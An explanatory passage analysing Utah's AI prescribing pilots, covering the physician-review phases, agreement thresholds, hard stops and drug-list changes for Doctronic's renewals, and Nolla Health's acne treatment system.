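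The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, since a physician who checks each renewal can stop a bad one, but it doesn't address the board's concern about later phases, when a prescription goes out before a physician checks it. The officials wrote that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before phase two, but they gave no benchmark for it.

The board's chair, Alan Smith, was also unhappy about how the state had treated its members. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the message had been "you don't have a say in it". According to the newspaper, none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor. The office says it now meets regularly with a working group of the board and presents new proposals to it.

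Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected in May to a design that shifts from continuous to occasional human review. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. TechTarget reports that Mello, who studies health policy and law at Stanford, saw a risk that companies could make major changes to an accepted tool without the same scrutiny. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a patient is injured.

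Requiring independent evidence is reasonable, but researchers can't show that the system is safe without advance approval until someone tests it that way. Phase two is a way to gather that evidence. Its risk depends on how soon physicians read each renewal. If they read it within an hour, they can often stop the patient from collecting the medicine, but after two weeks the patient may already have taken half of a 30-day supply.

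### A standard that other channels don't meet

Some critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 and agreed that one would be more informative than a list of filled prescriptions. A full record might show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug.

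But officials pointed out that many people already get prescriptions from someone who hasn't seen their record. Emergency doctors often rely on the patient's memory or Surescripts. Telehealth doctors renew medicines for patients they don't know, and in busy clinics a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. In Utah, pharmacists can provide 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. A strict rule would therefore hold AI to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels".

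This is a version of the double-standard argument, and the same memo contains the main objections to it. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them, but a text conversation with an AI system provides neither an examination nor that familiarity. A patient's history also matters most in long-term treatment, because the right dose can depend on how their kidney function, blood pressure or mood has changed. The officials concluded that the comparison was "not a complete defense" of the pilot.

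The comparison is also based on how much information each prescriber has, not how many patients each one harms. The memo gives no rate of harmful renewals for telehealth doctors, pharmacists or busy clinics, and national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, according to the memo. If those channels often renew drugs that patients should have stopped, matching them is a poor target. The state would need to have the same reviewers grade a sample of ordinary renewals before applying the non-inferiority rule.

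Officials also argued that patients are harmed when they can't get their medicine. They cited estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The first figure is a good reason to measure benefits separately for people without a primary care provider. The deaths figure is weak evidence of how much this pilot could help, since people also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals would help only some of them.

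As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic ask patients, on their first or second visit, to share their records or accept a free video appointment. Those who declined both could still get a renewal, but the company would record why. This keeps the service open to people with no regular doctor. However, a patient whose record contains a warning can also decline, perhaps without knowing that the warning matters.

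### Changes to the drug list

The memo also proposed tighter rules for drugs that members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had questioned.

| Medicine | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations; escalate after any "yes"; require laboratory results and physician visits |
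| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; regular physician visits for long-term prednisone |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, according to its FAQ. These changes follow the rule that risk should be as low as practicable. Leaving out flecainide could prevent a death and would greatly inconvenience few patients, and this was clear without knowing how often the system mishandled the drug.

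They also weaken one of the office's arguments. In the memo, the office argues that a full medical record is less important because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also asks for laboratory results before Doctronic renews some of the remaining drugs. The board members' criticism led to safeguards that the original review had missed, which is a good reason to consult board members before the next pilot starts.

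Officials also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about AI renewals. The original terms would have left injured patients to bear most of the cost of the pilot's errors, though they didn't affect the rate of harm.

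### Nolla Health's acne pilot

Utah has also approved refill pilots by two other companies, Legion Health and August AI. On 5 October 2026, it allowed Nolla Health's AI to start patients on treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the system treats acne for a subscription starting at $4.99 a month. Patients answer questions and upload photographs of their face, the AI recommends a treatment, and the patients then check in every week. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot.

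Diagnosing a condition and choosing a drug is harder than renewing a prescription, but the state has kept the possible harm small. The system can prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, so a wrong answer is more likely to cause a rash than serious harm. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. Rules called hard stops block or escalate cases in which the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

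| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Diagnose acne and start treatment |
| Approval before issue | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per group | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Rate needed to advance | None in the contract | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Later review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
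| Final stage | 5% to 10% each month | Samples |
| Automatic return to full review | None in the contract | After a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure |

Accounts of Nolla's later stages differ slightly. Bruce reports that full review ends with the 500th patient and that physicians then check a weekly sample. KSL reports that the second stage alone covers about 500 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes weekly reviews in the second stage, followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of cases.

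Nolla's rules are closer to a threshold than Doctronic's because they require 95% agreement and a return to full review after any severe adverse event, even if the system had gained independence. Doctronic's 91% agreement on renewals would fall short of that standard. Using two physicians also lets the state measure how often doctors disagree about the same patient.

The 95% threshold is still an agreement rate and has the same weaknesses as other agreement rates. It is also a loose limit with only 100 patients, because if physicians disagreed with the AI about five of them, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. The office refers to "hundreds of cases" before a system can advance. If that means more than the first 100 patients, the range would be narrower.

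The hard-stop rule measures safety more directly because it counts a specific dangerous mistake. But how strong a test it is depends on how many patients should trigger a hard stop. If only 20 of the first 100 should, and the system catches them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such patients in the long run. Nolla could test this much more thoroughly before release by running the system on several thousand simulated patients who are pregnant, too young or severely affected.

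### Status in late 2026

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that physicians were still reviewing all of Doctronic's renewals, although the company expected to fully automate them soon. Doctronic's first 12-month term ran until October 2026. The office says that any continuation requires its decision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* lists no release between 5 October and 4 November about an extension or a move to phase two.

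Nolla's pilot is due to run for a year, and the same list includes no results from it. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, has already told KSL that he would like to treat patients as young as 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. Hormonal contraceptives can cause blood clots, so an agreement rate measured on acne creams would be poor evidence that the system can prescribe contraceptives safely.
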